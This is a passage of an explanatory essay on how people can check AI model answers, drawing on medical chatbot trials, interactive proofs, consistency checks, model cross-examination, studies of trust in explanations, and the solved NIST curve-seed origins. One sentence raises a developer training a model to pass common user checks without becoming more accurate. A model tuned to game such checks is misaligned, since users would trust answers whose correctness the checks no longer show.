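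Developers usually measure a model's medical ability with exam questions, so Bean and colleagues tested whether exam scores would have predicted the trial's results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a standard set drawn from medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores on the questions for a given scenario had little relation to how well users did on it. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

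Some of this mismatch may be chance, because a few scenarios had very few matching questions. Tinnitus had only six, so each question changed its score by almost 17 points. The gap between the exam scores and the users' scores is too large and consistent to be chance. For naming conditions, the model's exam score was higher than the users' score in all 30 comparisons.

The researchers then had GPT-4o simulate patients with no medical knowledge, who consulted each of the three models about the scenarios in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants. Their choices also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten patients chose the right course of action or none did.

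The simulation did not even show which scenarios people would find hard. For choosing a course of action with GPT-4o, the regression slope was 0.33, so when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than another, real people scored only about 3 points higher. For naming conditions, all the slopes were close to zero or slightly negative, with wide margins of error. A model told to act as though it has no medical knowledge still has that knowledge, so it can probably decide more easily than a layperson which symptoms to report and which suggestions to believe.

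### Old models, imagined illness and paid volunteers

All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at medical conversation. On *MedMT-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can follow long medical conversations, GPT-4o scored about a third and GPT-5 about 60%. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) tested 12 models on 211 mistakes that medical experts had confirmed. The GPT-5 models answered correctly at least 39% of the time, compared with at most 15% for GPT-4o. These scores look low partly because the test includes only cases that a model had already gotten wrong.

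Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better. The two newer tests don't settle this, because neither involved members of the public trying to reach a decision. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) makes a similar criticism of medical benchmarks in general, which start from a case someone has already described.

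Newer models still need users to give them the right information. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* used clinical data from people with low back pain to compare the models' answers when they had only the main complaint with their answers after a structured questionnaire. The questionnaire generally improved their diagnoses, but only ChatGPT 5.1 became significantly better at judging what care the patient needed.

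Researchers sent 960 queries based on 60 clinical cases to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, according to heise's *ChatGPT Health*. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reports that the service was more likely to suggest less urgent care when the user, or a relative the user mentioned, played the symptoms down. A patient who underestimates an illness may get advice that repeats the mistake. Here too the researchers wrote the queries themselves, so the study cannot show what patients would have done with the advice.

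The Oxford participants were not ill, and it is hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse. Real patients can feel where it hurts and have a strong reason to get the answer right, but they may also be frightened or in pain, and nobody hands them a written account of their symptoms. They do make some of the same mistakes. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,000 real conversations about health and found incomplete context and leading questions among them, but did not measure how often these led people to a wrong conclusion.

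The participants received £2.25 each, a weak incentive to think hard. But the control group was paid the same and named relevant conditions more often, so low pay cannot by itself explain why the AI users did worse. It could still explain part of the gap between the users and the models working alone. The choice of illnesses may also have favoured the control group, because the doctors picked common conditions, which health websites cover best. Bean and colleagues say the results might differ for rare ones.

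### Later studies with patients and the public

Cotte and colleagues had more encouraging results with patients who used an AI platform to assess their own symptoms. The patients became less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately, according to a summary by Cheng (2026), *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*. The platform was made for assessing symptoms, so a general chatbot that waits for the user to describe the problem might not do as well. The study also measured where patients sought care rather than whether they could identify their condition.

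The best evidence that an AI system can get the necessary facts from real patients comes from *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), which tested Google's AMIE, a system based on Gemini 2.5, at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred patients talked to AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched each conversation in case it became unsafe, and no doctor had to stop one. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the study's publication in October 2026.

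AMIE runs the conversation much as a librarian runs a reference interview. It tracks possible diagnoses and missing information, and uses both to choose its next question. Before giving an assessment, it summarises what it has understood and invites the patient to correct it. Two patients turned out to want to discuss something other than the recorded reason for their visit. The researchers excluded them because their real reasons, pregnancy and mental health, were outside the study.

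Eight weeks after the appointments, the researchers looked up the final diagnoses of the 98 patients who had attended. AMIE's first seven suggestions had included the diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 cases (90%). This match was in the top three in 73 cases and first in 55 (56%). This suggests that having the model ask the questions could avoid much of the first loss in the Oxford trial.

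The 90% is probably somewhat too high, though. The patients' doctors received AMIE's suggestions before the appointment, so the suggestions could have influenced the diagnoses that the researchers later used to grade them. AMIE tended to score higher on the 52 of 98 cases in which no diagnostic test confirmed the diagnosis, which may be due to this influence or to those patients having simpler complaints. The study also excluded emergencies and anyone who could not use a computer or other device larger than a phone, and it had no comparison group.

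AMIE's success is weak evidence about the second loss, because a doctor sorted through the suggestions. A patient who trusted the first diagnosis on the list would have been wrong 44% of the time. One who read the whole list would have faced the Oxford participants' problem of choosing among conditions, with up to seven to choose from.

A much larger trial could show more directly how people use a model's suggestions. Its registration, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (Huazhong University of Science and Technology), describes 6,360 members of the public who each read one of 48 short cases. They guessed up to three causes and chose a level of care, then used either the DeepSeek model or a search engine and answered again. Their first guesses would show what they could have named without help, which is uncertain from the Oxford figures.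 The registration lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

The study's exclusion rules could make a fair comparison difficult. The researchers planned to drop anyone in the search group who finished in under three minutes, but anyone in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six. If people who hurry do worse, this would remove more weak answers from the DeepSeek group. The researchers also planned to exclude people who answered "don't know", who may have the least domain knowledge.

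## Checking an answer by asking more questions

One participant in the Oxford trial seems to have held back some information and later used it to test the model's suggestions. Asking more questions is the easiest way to check an answer because it needs no other source. Computer scientists have proved that, for certain problems, a weak checker can catch almost any error by a much stronger answerer this way. The follow-up questions people ask AI models have no such guarantee. Some still catch a good share of mistakes, but they tend to miss those caused by a poor original question.

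### Freivalds' test

Suppose an answerer multiplies two large matrices (grids of numbers), *A* and *B*, and reports the product as *C*. The checker wants to know whether *C* is right without redoing the multiplication. In 1977, the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to find out. The checker picks a random column of zeros and ones, *r*. If *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, then multiplying *B* by *r*, and then *A* by the result, must give the same numbers as multiplying *C* by *r*.

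As a small example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Each number in the product comes from a row of *A* and a column of *B*, so the top left number is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. The correct product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). Suppose the answerer claims the product is *C*, with the rows (4, 6) and (10, 13), so the last number is wrong. The checker can choose from four possible columns.

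| Random column *r* | *r* times *B*, then times *A* | *r* times *C* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Error caught |

A checker who picks *r* at random catches this error half the time. For matrices of any size, the chance of catching a wrong product is at least a half. If a number in *C* is wrong by *d*, switching the digit of *r* that multiplies it from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results by *d*, whatever the other digits are. The gap therefore can't be zero for both values of the digit.

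A correct product always passes, and the probability that a wrong one passes *k* rounds is at most 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, or 1 in 1,024 for ten rounds and about one in a million for twenty. The test saves no work on a 2 by 2 example, but multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while each round of the test takes about three million.

### Proving that two graphs differ

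In Freivalds' test, the checker does all the arithmetic, but a checker can also use the answerer's replies, even if the answerer may be lying. The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are the same if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. An answerer can prove that two graphs are the same by giving the relabelling. Proving that they differ looks much harder, because it means showing that no relabelling works, and 20 points have about 2.4 quintillion relabellings.

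Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way to check the claim with questions. The checker secretly flips a coin to choose one of the graphs, shuffles its labels at random, shows the answerer the result and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs differ, a strong enough answerer can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so even an answerer with unlimited computing power can only guess. Its chance of guessing right in all *k* rounds is 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. The checker never has to compare the graphs and only needs to remember the coin flips.

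An exchange like this is an *interactive proof* if an honest answerer can convince the checker of a true claim, and any answerer, however clever or dishonest, has only a small chance of convincing the checker of a false one. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory has an interactive proof, even if solving it would take impractically long.

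The tenant needs to check a similar claim, that no other rule overrides the rule on damage. But nobody has a way to change a question about deposit law while keeping the right answer the same, as the checker can do by shuffling a graph.

### What makes a question a good check

These tests work because the checker asks questions that the answerer cannot predict and whose replies the checker can judge. An answerer who knew that *r* would be (1, 0) could get the first column of *C* right, put anything in the second, and still pass. One who saw the coin flip could name the right graph every time, whether or not the graphs differed.

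Secrecy matters less than unpredictability. In 1986, Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that a checker can replace any interactive proof that uses hidden coin flips with one that uses public flips and two more rounds. The answerer then sees each flip, but only after it happens.

Asking "Are you sure?" doesn't help the tenant check the answer, because the tenant cannot judge whether a yes is justified and the model can easily answer yes whether it is right or wrong. The Oxford participant did better. A patient who has not mentioned a symptom can ask what else a suggested illness would cause, and see whether the symptom comes up. The patient can judge the reply, and the model has no information about which symptom the patient is checking for. This check gives no error bound, though, because several illnesses may share the symptom. The tenant can't easily do the same, because nothing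 the tenant remembers about the flat would confirm what the law is.

### Asking for answers that must agree

Even if the tenant cannot judge a single reply, they can compare several. When two replies contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the tenant can often spot the contradiction without knowing the law.

| Check | What the tenant might do |
|---|---|
| Ask again | Put the same question in a new conversation |
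| Reword | Ask as the landlord: "I emailed the list 20 days after my tenant left. Can I keep $900 for repainting?" |
| Ask for a consequence | "What was the last day on which he could have sent the list?" |
| Use a second model | Have another company's model question the first one about its answer |

Repeating the question in a new conversation is better than repeating it in the old one, because models tend to rely on their own earlier answers, as Laban and colleagues found. Similarly, some interactive proofs use two answerers who cannot communicate during questioning, which lets a checker verify even harder claims than one answerer would. The two may have agreed on a story beforehand, but the checker's questions are designed to expose any false story. The tenant's repeated question isn't designed to do that, and two sessions with the same model can easily give the same wrong answer.

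Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed a general method for testing models whose answers people cannot check directly. They looked for questions whose true answers must fit together in a known way, even if nobody knows the answers. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

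The first test used Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than people do. Rotating a board with no pawns and no castling does not change who is winning, so the program should evaluate the position the same way. It usually did, but in 0.6% of 200,000 positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed the evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In one case, the estimated chance of winning changed by 69%. Someone who knows only the rules of chess can see that the program has made a mistake, though not which evaluation is wrong.

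Fluri and colleagues also had two OpenAI models forecast future events. The table shows how often the forecasts strongly violated a rule they should have obeyed.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that something will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities such as sporting records move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
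| The chance that two events both happen is the same whichever one the calculation starts from (Bayes' rule) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The high figures for Bayes' rule are partly due to how the researchers measured violations. For the rules on opposites and rewording, forecasts had to disagree by more than 20 percentage points to count as a strong violation. For Bayes' rule, the researchers took a square root first, so a disagreement of just over 4 points was enough.

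These models are long out of date, and the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 suggests that newer ones would break the simpler rules less often. But fewer contradictions may not mean more accurate answers. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the rule on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations of the rule on rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A developer could also train a model to pass the checks that users commonly try without making its answers more accurate. Consistency checks, like the mathematical tests, are more informative when the answerer has not prepared for them.

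### Cross-examining a model

A person who can't think of good checking questions can have a model write them. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, had one model cross-examine another about a factual claim. The examiner wrote questions, could ask follow-ups for up to five rounds, and then judged whether the claim was correct, without consulting any outside source. One claim was that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage was, the other model named Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim.

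The researchers used four sets of factual questions, examined each claim three times, and took the majority verdict. With ChatGPT as both examiner and examinee, the examiner caught between 76% and 84% of the false claims, depending on the set. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught between 18% and 36%.

ChatGPT answered 77.2% of the trivia questions correctly. At the rates Cohen and colleagues report, an examiner checking 1,000 such answers without outside evidence would reject 184 of the 228 wrong ones, along with about 34 right ones. About 44 of the 782 accepted answers would be wrong, so the error rate would fall from 22.8% to 5.6%.

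The examiner was the same model as the one it questioned, so it had no extra knowledge. It succeeded by asking for the same fact in different words, breaking the claim into steps and asking about things that would have to be true if the claim were. Of ChatGPT's correct detections that the researchers analysed, 87.5% included a question of this last kind. A tenant could use these techniques by asking, "What would have to be different for the answer to be the opposite?" This needs no knowledge of housing law, and a good reply would mention the deadline, but the tenant still depends on the model to bring it up.

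### Errors that survive repeated questions

In the conversations Cohen and colleagues analysed, the model also got the follow-up questions wrong in about 80% of the cases where cross-examination failed and the examiner accepted a false claim. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners. When the examiner asked how many corners it had, the model repeated that there were eight and added that three edges met at each. An octahedron has six corners, with four edges meeting at each. Both of the model's answers describe a cube, so they were consistent with each other despite being wrong.

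A better question, such as how many edges and faces the octahedron has, could have exposed this error. For solids like these, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. If the model had correctly answered 12 edges and 8 faces, its earlier claim of eight corners would have given 8 − 12 + 8 = 4. But an examiner has to know the formula to see the contradiction, so the inconsistencies a person can find also depend on their domain knowledge. And if the model had gone on describing a cube, with 12 edges and 6 faces, its answers would have passed even this test.

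A model may repeat an error because the error is common in the text it learned from. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tested models on 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. The best model at the time answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. A user who asks about a common myth several times may get the same false answer each time.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such stable errors are. Whenever a model answered a question wrongly, they had it answer the same question 15 more times. If all the answers meant the same thing, they counted the error as *self-consistent*. They tested nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). On science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one attempt to the next, but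 about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

This makes asking again less useful as models improve. Suppose a small model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, and 10 of these errors are self-consistent. Asking again could reveal the other 20. If a larger model gets 15 wrong, and 10 of these are also self-consistent, asking again could reveal only 5. The larger model makes fewer errors, but asking again could reveal only a third of them instead of two-thirds. Tan and colleagues tested fairly small models from 2024, so the pattern may not hold for the latest ones.

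They also report that a detector that looks for varying answers did no better than chance on self-consistent errors. This follows almost directly from the definition, since these are errors where the answers don't vary. Other methods also did worse on them, which is more informative. These methods included having the model judge whether its own answer was true and training a classifier on the model's internal activity.

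Asking a different model helps more. When one Qwen model made a self-consistent error, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. If a tenant asked two companies' models and one was wrong in this way, the two would often disagree. The tenant would still usually need outside evidence to work out which was right.

But that 9.6% applies to errors that come from the model, because Tan and colleagues used complete questions with known answers. The tenant's error may come from an incomplete question. If the tenant tells five different models only about the scuffed walls, all five answers may explain the rule on damage, and none can take into account that the list was late. Agreement between models is weakest as evidence when the user has left out the deciding fact.

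Repeated answers can still make people more confident. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people answered factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT, then tried again using follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases and corrected a wrong one in the other three. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. One reason they gave for the increase was that ChatGPT had given the same answer several times.

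### What an explanation does to the user's judgement

A user can ask the model to explain an answer instead of testing the answer with new questions. An explanation gives the user more to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people judge whether claims were true, in groups of 16 that each got different help or none. People without help were right 59% of the time. Those who read ChatGPT's explanations were right 74% of the time, about as often as those who read Wikipedia passages, and took less than half as long. But when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, they were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who judged the same claims without help. Some said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

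The researchers also had ChatGPT argue both for and against each claim. This raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where the ordinary explanation was right. Since the gain was 21 points and the loss 14, arguing both sides would improve overall accuracy only if the model's ordinary explanations were right less than 60% of the time, and ChatGPT's were right 78% of the time. Even above that threshold, two-sided explanations could still be worth using if trusting a wrong answer did much more harm than doubting a right one.

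Kim and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI model called "Theta". Theta was right half the time. Its responses gave an answer, either alone or with an explanation, links to sources, or both. Participants could also write a follow-up question, but they got no reply.

| What Theta's reply contained | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Wanted to ask a follow-up question when Theta was wrong |
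|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

People often agreed with wrong answers, partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a link.

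Explanations made people less likely to want to ask follow-up questions, and this effect matters most for anyone who hopes to check an answer that way. When Theta was wrong, an explanation cut the share of people who wanted to ask something else from about two-thirds to just over a quarter. The drop was about as large when Theta was right, so the reason people stopped asking was not that the explanation had correctly settled the question.

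Contradictions in an explanation helped people reject wrong answers, but most people still accepted them. One of Theta's wrong answers included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which put the share at about half. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions like this, which were in plain view and took no specialist knowledge to spot. People agreed with those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

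Newer studies disagree about how much explanations help. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones and did not meaningfully improve accuracy. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling when to follow it.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were too hard for them to solve. Some saw only a model's answer, while others also saw its *reasoning trace* (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust, which they define as the share of accepted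 answers that are wrong. By that definition, though, false trust was highest when people saw only the answer, at 47.3%. It was 41.9% with reasoning traces and 43.9% with one-sided arguments.

Their conclusion better fits a different measure, the share of wrong answers that people accepted. Calculated from the published accuracy figures, that share was about 53% with no explanation, 55% with a reasoning trace, 58% with a one-sided argument and 47% with arguments for and against. Each group had only 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

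*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides the clearest result in favour of explanations. It used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw a model's explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only its answers. When the model was wrong, the figures were 47.5% and 27.5%.

The difference is probably because LSAT questions test reasoning about a short text that contains everything the reader needs, so the reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. They can't do that with an explanation of a fact they don't know or a physics problem beyond their ability. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes judging explanations by *error verifiability*, or how well they help a person tell whether the answer is correct. By that standard, a kind of explanation that is useful for one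 question can be merely persuasive for another.

The tenant can use this when asking for an explanation, by requesting "List each fact your answer depends on, and what would change if it were different." The tenant can then compare those facts with the emails and the calendar. If the model lists the date of the landlord's statement, the tenant can check it in seconds. Asking the model to "Explain why he can keep the money" instead invites an argument for one side.

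### How often users challenge an answer

These techniques only help people who use them. The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, excluding greetings and other trivial exchanges. Another version of Claude recorded whether the user did each of 11 things that Anthropic associates with skilled use of AI. Users refined their work over several messages in 85.7% of the conversations, but they questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8%, pointed out that it might be missing context in 20.3%, and checked important facts in 8.7%.

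So most users kept talking to the model but did not visibly challenge it. Many may have had good reason, since a user who wants a friendlier email has little to verify, and Claude's reasoning may have been sound. Users can also check facts elsewhere without mentioning it, as Anthropic acknowledges. On the other hand, the sample probably over-represented early adopters, and it included only conversations with several exchanges, which leaves out users who ask one question and never challenge the answer.

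When Claude produced something such as a document or code, users were more careful about their requests but less critical of the results. They stated their goal in 64.0% of these conversations, versus 49.3% of others, and specified a format in 42.8%, versus 28.3%. But they questioned the reasoning in only 13.0%, versus 16.2%, and checked facts in 5.5%, versus 9.2%. Some may have run the code or shown the document to a colleague instead. Others may have assumed the work was correct because it looked finished.

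## Checking an answer against outside evidence

Follow-up questions let a user compare a model's answers with one another or with another model's. A statute, a dictionary or a published number can show that an answer is wrong even when every model repeats it. Outside evidence settles a question for a non-expert when the model giving the answer doesn't control the evidence, the non-expert can make the comparison, and they know beforehand which result would count against the answer. The tenant's check of the dates against the statute's deadline meets all three conditions.

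Few questions look that simple, but some very hard ones become that simple once someone has found the answer.

### The origin of the NIST curves

In 2000, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, which computers use to confirm that a website or a piece of software is genuine. The main curves have the form *y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b* (mod *p*), as Cook explains in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (2026). For nearly every value of *b*, nobody knows a practical way to break the signatures, but someone who knew of rare weak values could pick one on purpose. To prevent this, the standard requires *b* to be computed from a starting number, the *seed*, using a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can control the result.

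The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining them, and it could have tried many seeds until one produced a weak curve. It was reasonable to suspect this because, according to Cook, the agency had put a backdoor in a different NIST standard. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes the best explanation anyone had. Jerry Solinas, a long-serving NSA employee, remembered hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but not the exact words. People tried many phrases without finding a match.

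Faridi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2026) that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude in October 2026 without mentioning the joke. Claude solved it in under half an hour. Leaving out the joke may have helped, since a question that assumes a false origin can lead to a search for the wrong thing, but this is a guess without a second trial that included the joke.

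*What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) describes the method. Claude guessed that a program from the 1990s had made the seeds with an ordinary random number generator, and looked for traces of one. In some seeds, every block of 32 bits began with a zero, which would happen by chance once in 5,810 times. A generator called lrand48 leaves this trace because each number it returns has only 31 bits. The seeds of the main curves don't show it because they contain fewer bits of each number, but Claude could still reconstruct the generator's internal state from them. Such generators run backwards as easily as forwards, so Claude could work back to the starting values. For the seeds of NIST's five main curves, and of five similar curves in another standard, the starting values were clock readings between May 1997 and April 1998.

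Checking the answer takes far less skill than finding it. For the P-256 curve, the checker starts the generator at 871696354, the number of seconds from the start of 1970 to 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Each 20 bytes of output is a candidate seed. If the explanation is correct, the 1,842nd candidate will match every digit of the published seed, which begins C49D3608.

A wrong explanation could hardly pass this test by luck. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and none of the published seeds comes later than the 7,026th candidate, so there are roughly 440 billion combinations of starting time and position. Each has a 1 in 2<sup>160</sup> chance of matching a random 160-bit seed, so the chance that any of them would match is about 3 in 10<sup>37</sup>.

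Anthropic published code that regenerates the seeds. Such a program could be faked by storing the seeds and printing them, but the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda ruled this out by writing his own version, which produced the same seeds. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) also lists the starting times and candidate numbers. Valsorda had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier and had to pay it if the answer was right. A non-expert who can't read either program still has to trust someone other than themselves, but that no longer has to be Anthropic.

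### What the match leaves open

The rerun shows where the seeds came from, but most people had asked because they wanted to know whether the NSA had weakened the curves. Cook writes that the discovery showed the curves were not seeded with a backdoor. The match doesn't quite establish that, because in principle the NSA could have tried many clock readings and kept one that gave a weak curve.

Valsorda closes most of this gap by counting the available choices. The 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998 give about 2<sup>26</sup> starting times. The original program skipped about half of the usable candidates, and nobody knows why. For P-256, for example, the 876th candidate would also have worked. The count therefore allows any of the first 16 usable candidates from each starting time, which gives 2<sup>30</sup> seeds, about a billion. A technique that two cryptographers had proposed for hiding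 a weakness relied on 2<sup>70</sup> choices, about a trillion times as many.

The argument is convincing, but following it requires some understanding of how an attacker would look for weak curves. A non-expert can confirm the origin by comparing 40 digits, but has to take the conclusion about safety partly on trust.

### A perfect checker and the wrong theorem

Even a practically perfect checker leaves the same gap between what it confirms and what the user wanted to know. Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs. A person or an AI model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and the program tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. It rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, however persuasive the proof looks. Like the randomised test for matrix products, Lean lets people check work they could never have done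 themselves.

But Lean checks the theorem in the file, which may not be the theorem the user had in mind. Two results from 2026 show how close the two can be. Both concern the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*,  ∇·*u* = 0

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* is its pressure, *ν* is its viscosity, and *f* is any outside force acting on it. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a flow that starts smooth could "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time.

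In September 2026, OpenAI proved that for some smooth starting flow and some smooth force *f*, the solution to the Navier-Stokes equations blows up. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the result. OpenAI released a formal proof in Lean with the result, as Cook notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with a great deal of help from AI, proved that blow-up can happen with *f* = 0. Tao announced this in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), along with a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

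The November theorem implies the September one, because zero counts as a smooth force, but the reverse does not hold. The official statement of the prize problem allows a force, so the September proof was the right one for anyone asking about the prize. But someone who wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without an external force would have received a correct, computer-checked proof in September that did not answer their question. To notice this, they would have needed to see the *f* in the theorem's statement and know that it mattered, just as the tenant would have needed to know that the dates mattered.

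The statement of a theorem is far shorter than its proof, so Lean still saves the reader a lot of work. But understanding the statement takes domain knowledge, some of it about Lean itself. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 using Lean's natural numbers gives 0, because natural numbers cannot be negative. A theorem that uses subtraction can therefore be correct but mean something different from what a casual reader assumes.

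Hansen (2026) argues in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in its written paper. If so, checking the formal proof in Lean does not rule out a mistake in the written one. This matters to someone reading the paper to learn why the flow blows up, but it is no reason to doubt the theorem that Lean checked.

Hansen also proves that no computer program can faithfully translate every possible mathematical text, however ambiguous, into a formal language. A mathematician can still compare one formal statement with what its writer meant, but a non-expert usually needs someone with that expertise to do it.

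### When the check is a search

People check most everyday claims by searching the web, since these claims come with no program to rerun and no formal proof. Searching means choosing search terms and judging the pages that come up. Studies of expert and novice searchers have found that domain knowledge helps with both. Some of the skill, though, doesn't depend on the subject.

Wineburg and McGrew (2019), in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites. In one task, participants compared pages about bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the profession's main body, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. Every fact-checker judged the Academy's page more reliable. Historians often thought both were reliable,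 and most students preferred the College's.

The historians and students mainly stayed on each page and judged what they saw, such as the logo, references and professional tone. The fact-checkers glanced at the page, then opened new tabs to find out who was behind it. Wineburg and McGrew call this *lateral reading*. The fact-checkers reached better conclusions in a fraction of the time, without needing to know anything about children's medicine. They started by asking who ran the site, which they could check on other websites, while the historians and students relied mostly on evidence that the site's publisher controlled.

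The groups were small, and the method depends on someone having written about the source. It also tests the source rather than the claim. A tenant can use it to tell a state government's website from one run by a landlords' lobby group, but a reliable website may still describe a rule that doesn't apply to the tenant's case.

Searching for the claim itself can backfire. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reports five experiments in which people judged news articles. In the first, people randomly assigned to search online before judging were 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19%.

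In another experiment, people judged the same article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly doubted a false article, 17.6% changed to calling it true. Of those who had wrongly believed one, 5.8% changed to calling it false or misleading. At these rates, if 70 of 100 readers doubted a false article at first and 30 believed it, searching would mislead about 12 and correct about 2.

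The search terms seem to explain part of this. Of the searches that used a false article's headline or web address, 77% returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other searches about the articles. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". None of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, while 63% of those that included "engineered" did. Few reliable writers use that phrase, so a search for it mostly finds people who already believe the claim.

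People chose their own search terms, so some of the difference may come from who they were rather than what they typed. Searching also helped in some cases by increasing belief in true stories from little-trusted outlets. But the famine example shows that an answer assumed in the question can shape search results as well as a chat reply. A tenant who searches for "deduct repainting scuffed walls from deposit" will find many pages about damage. "New York security deposit rules" contains fewer assumptions and is more likely to bring up the deadline.

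### Specialist questions that a search could not settle

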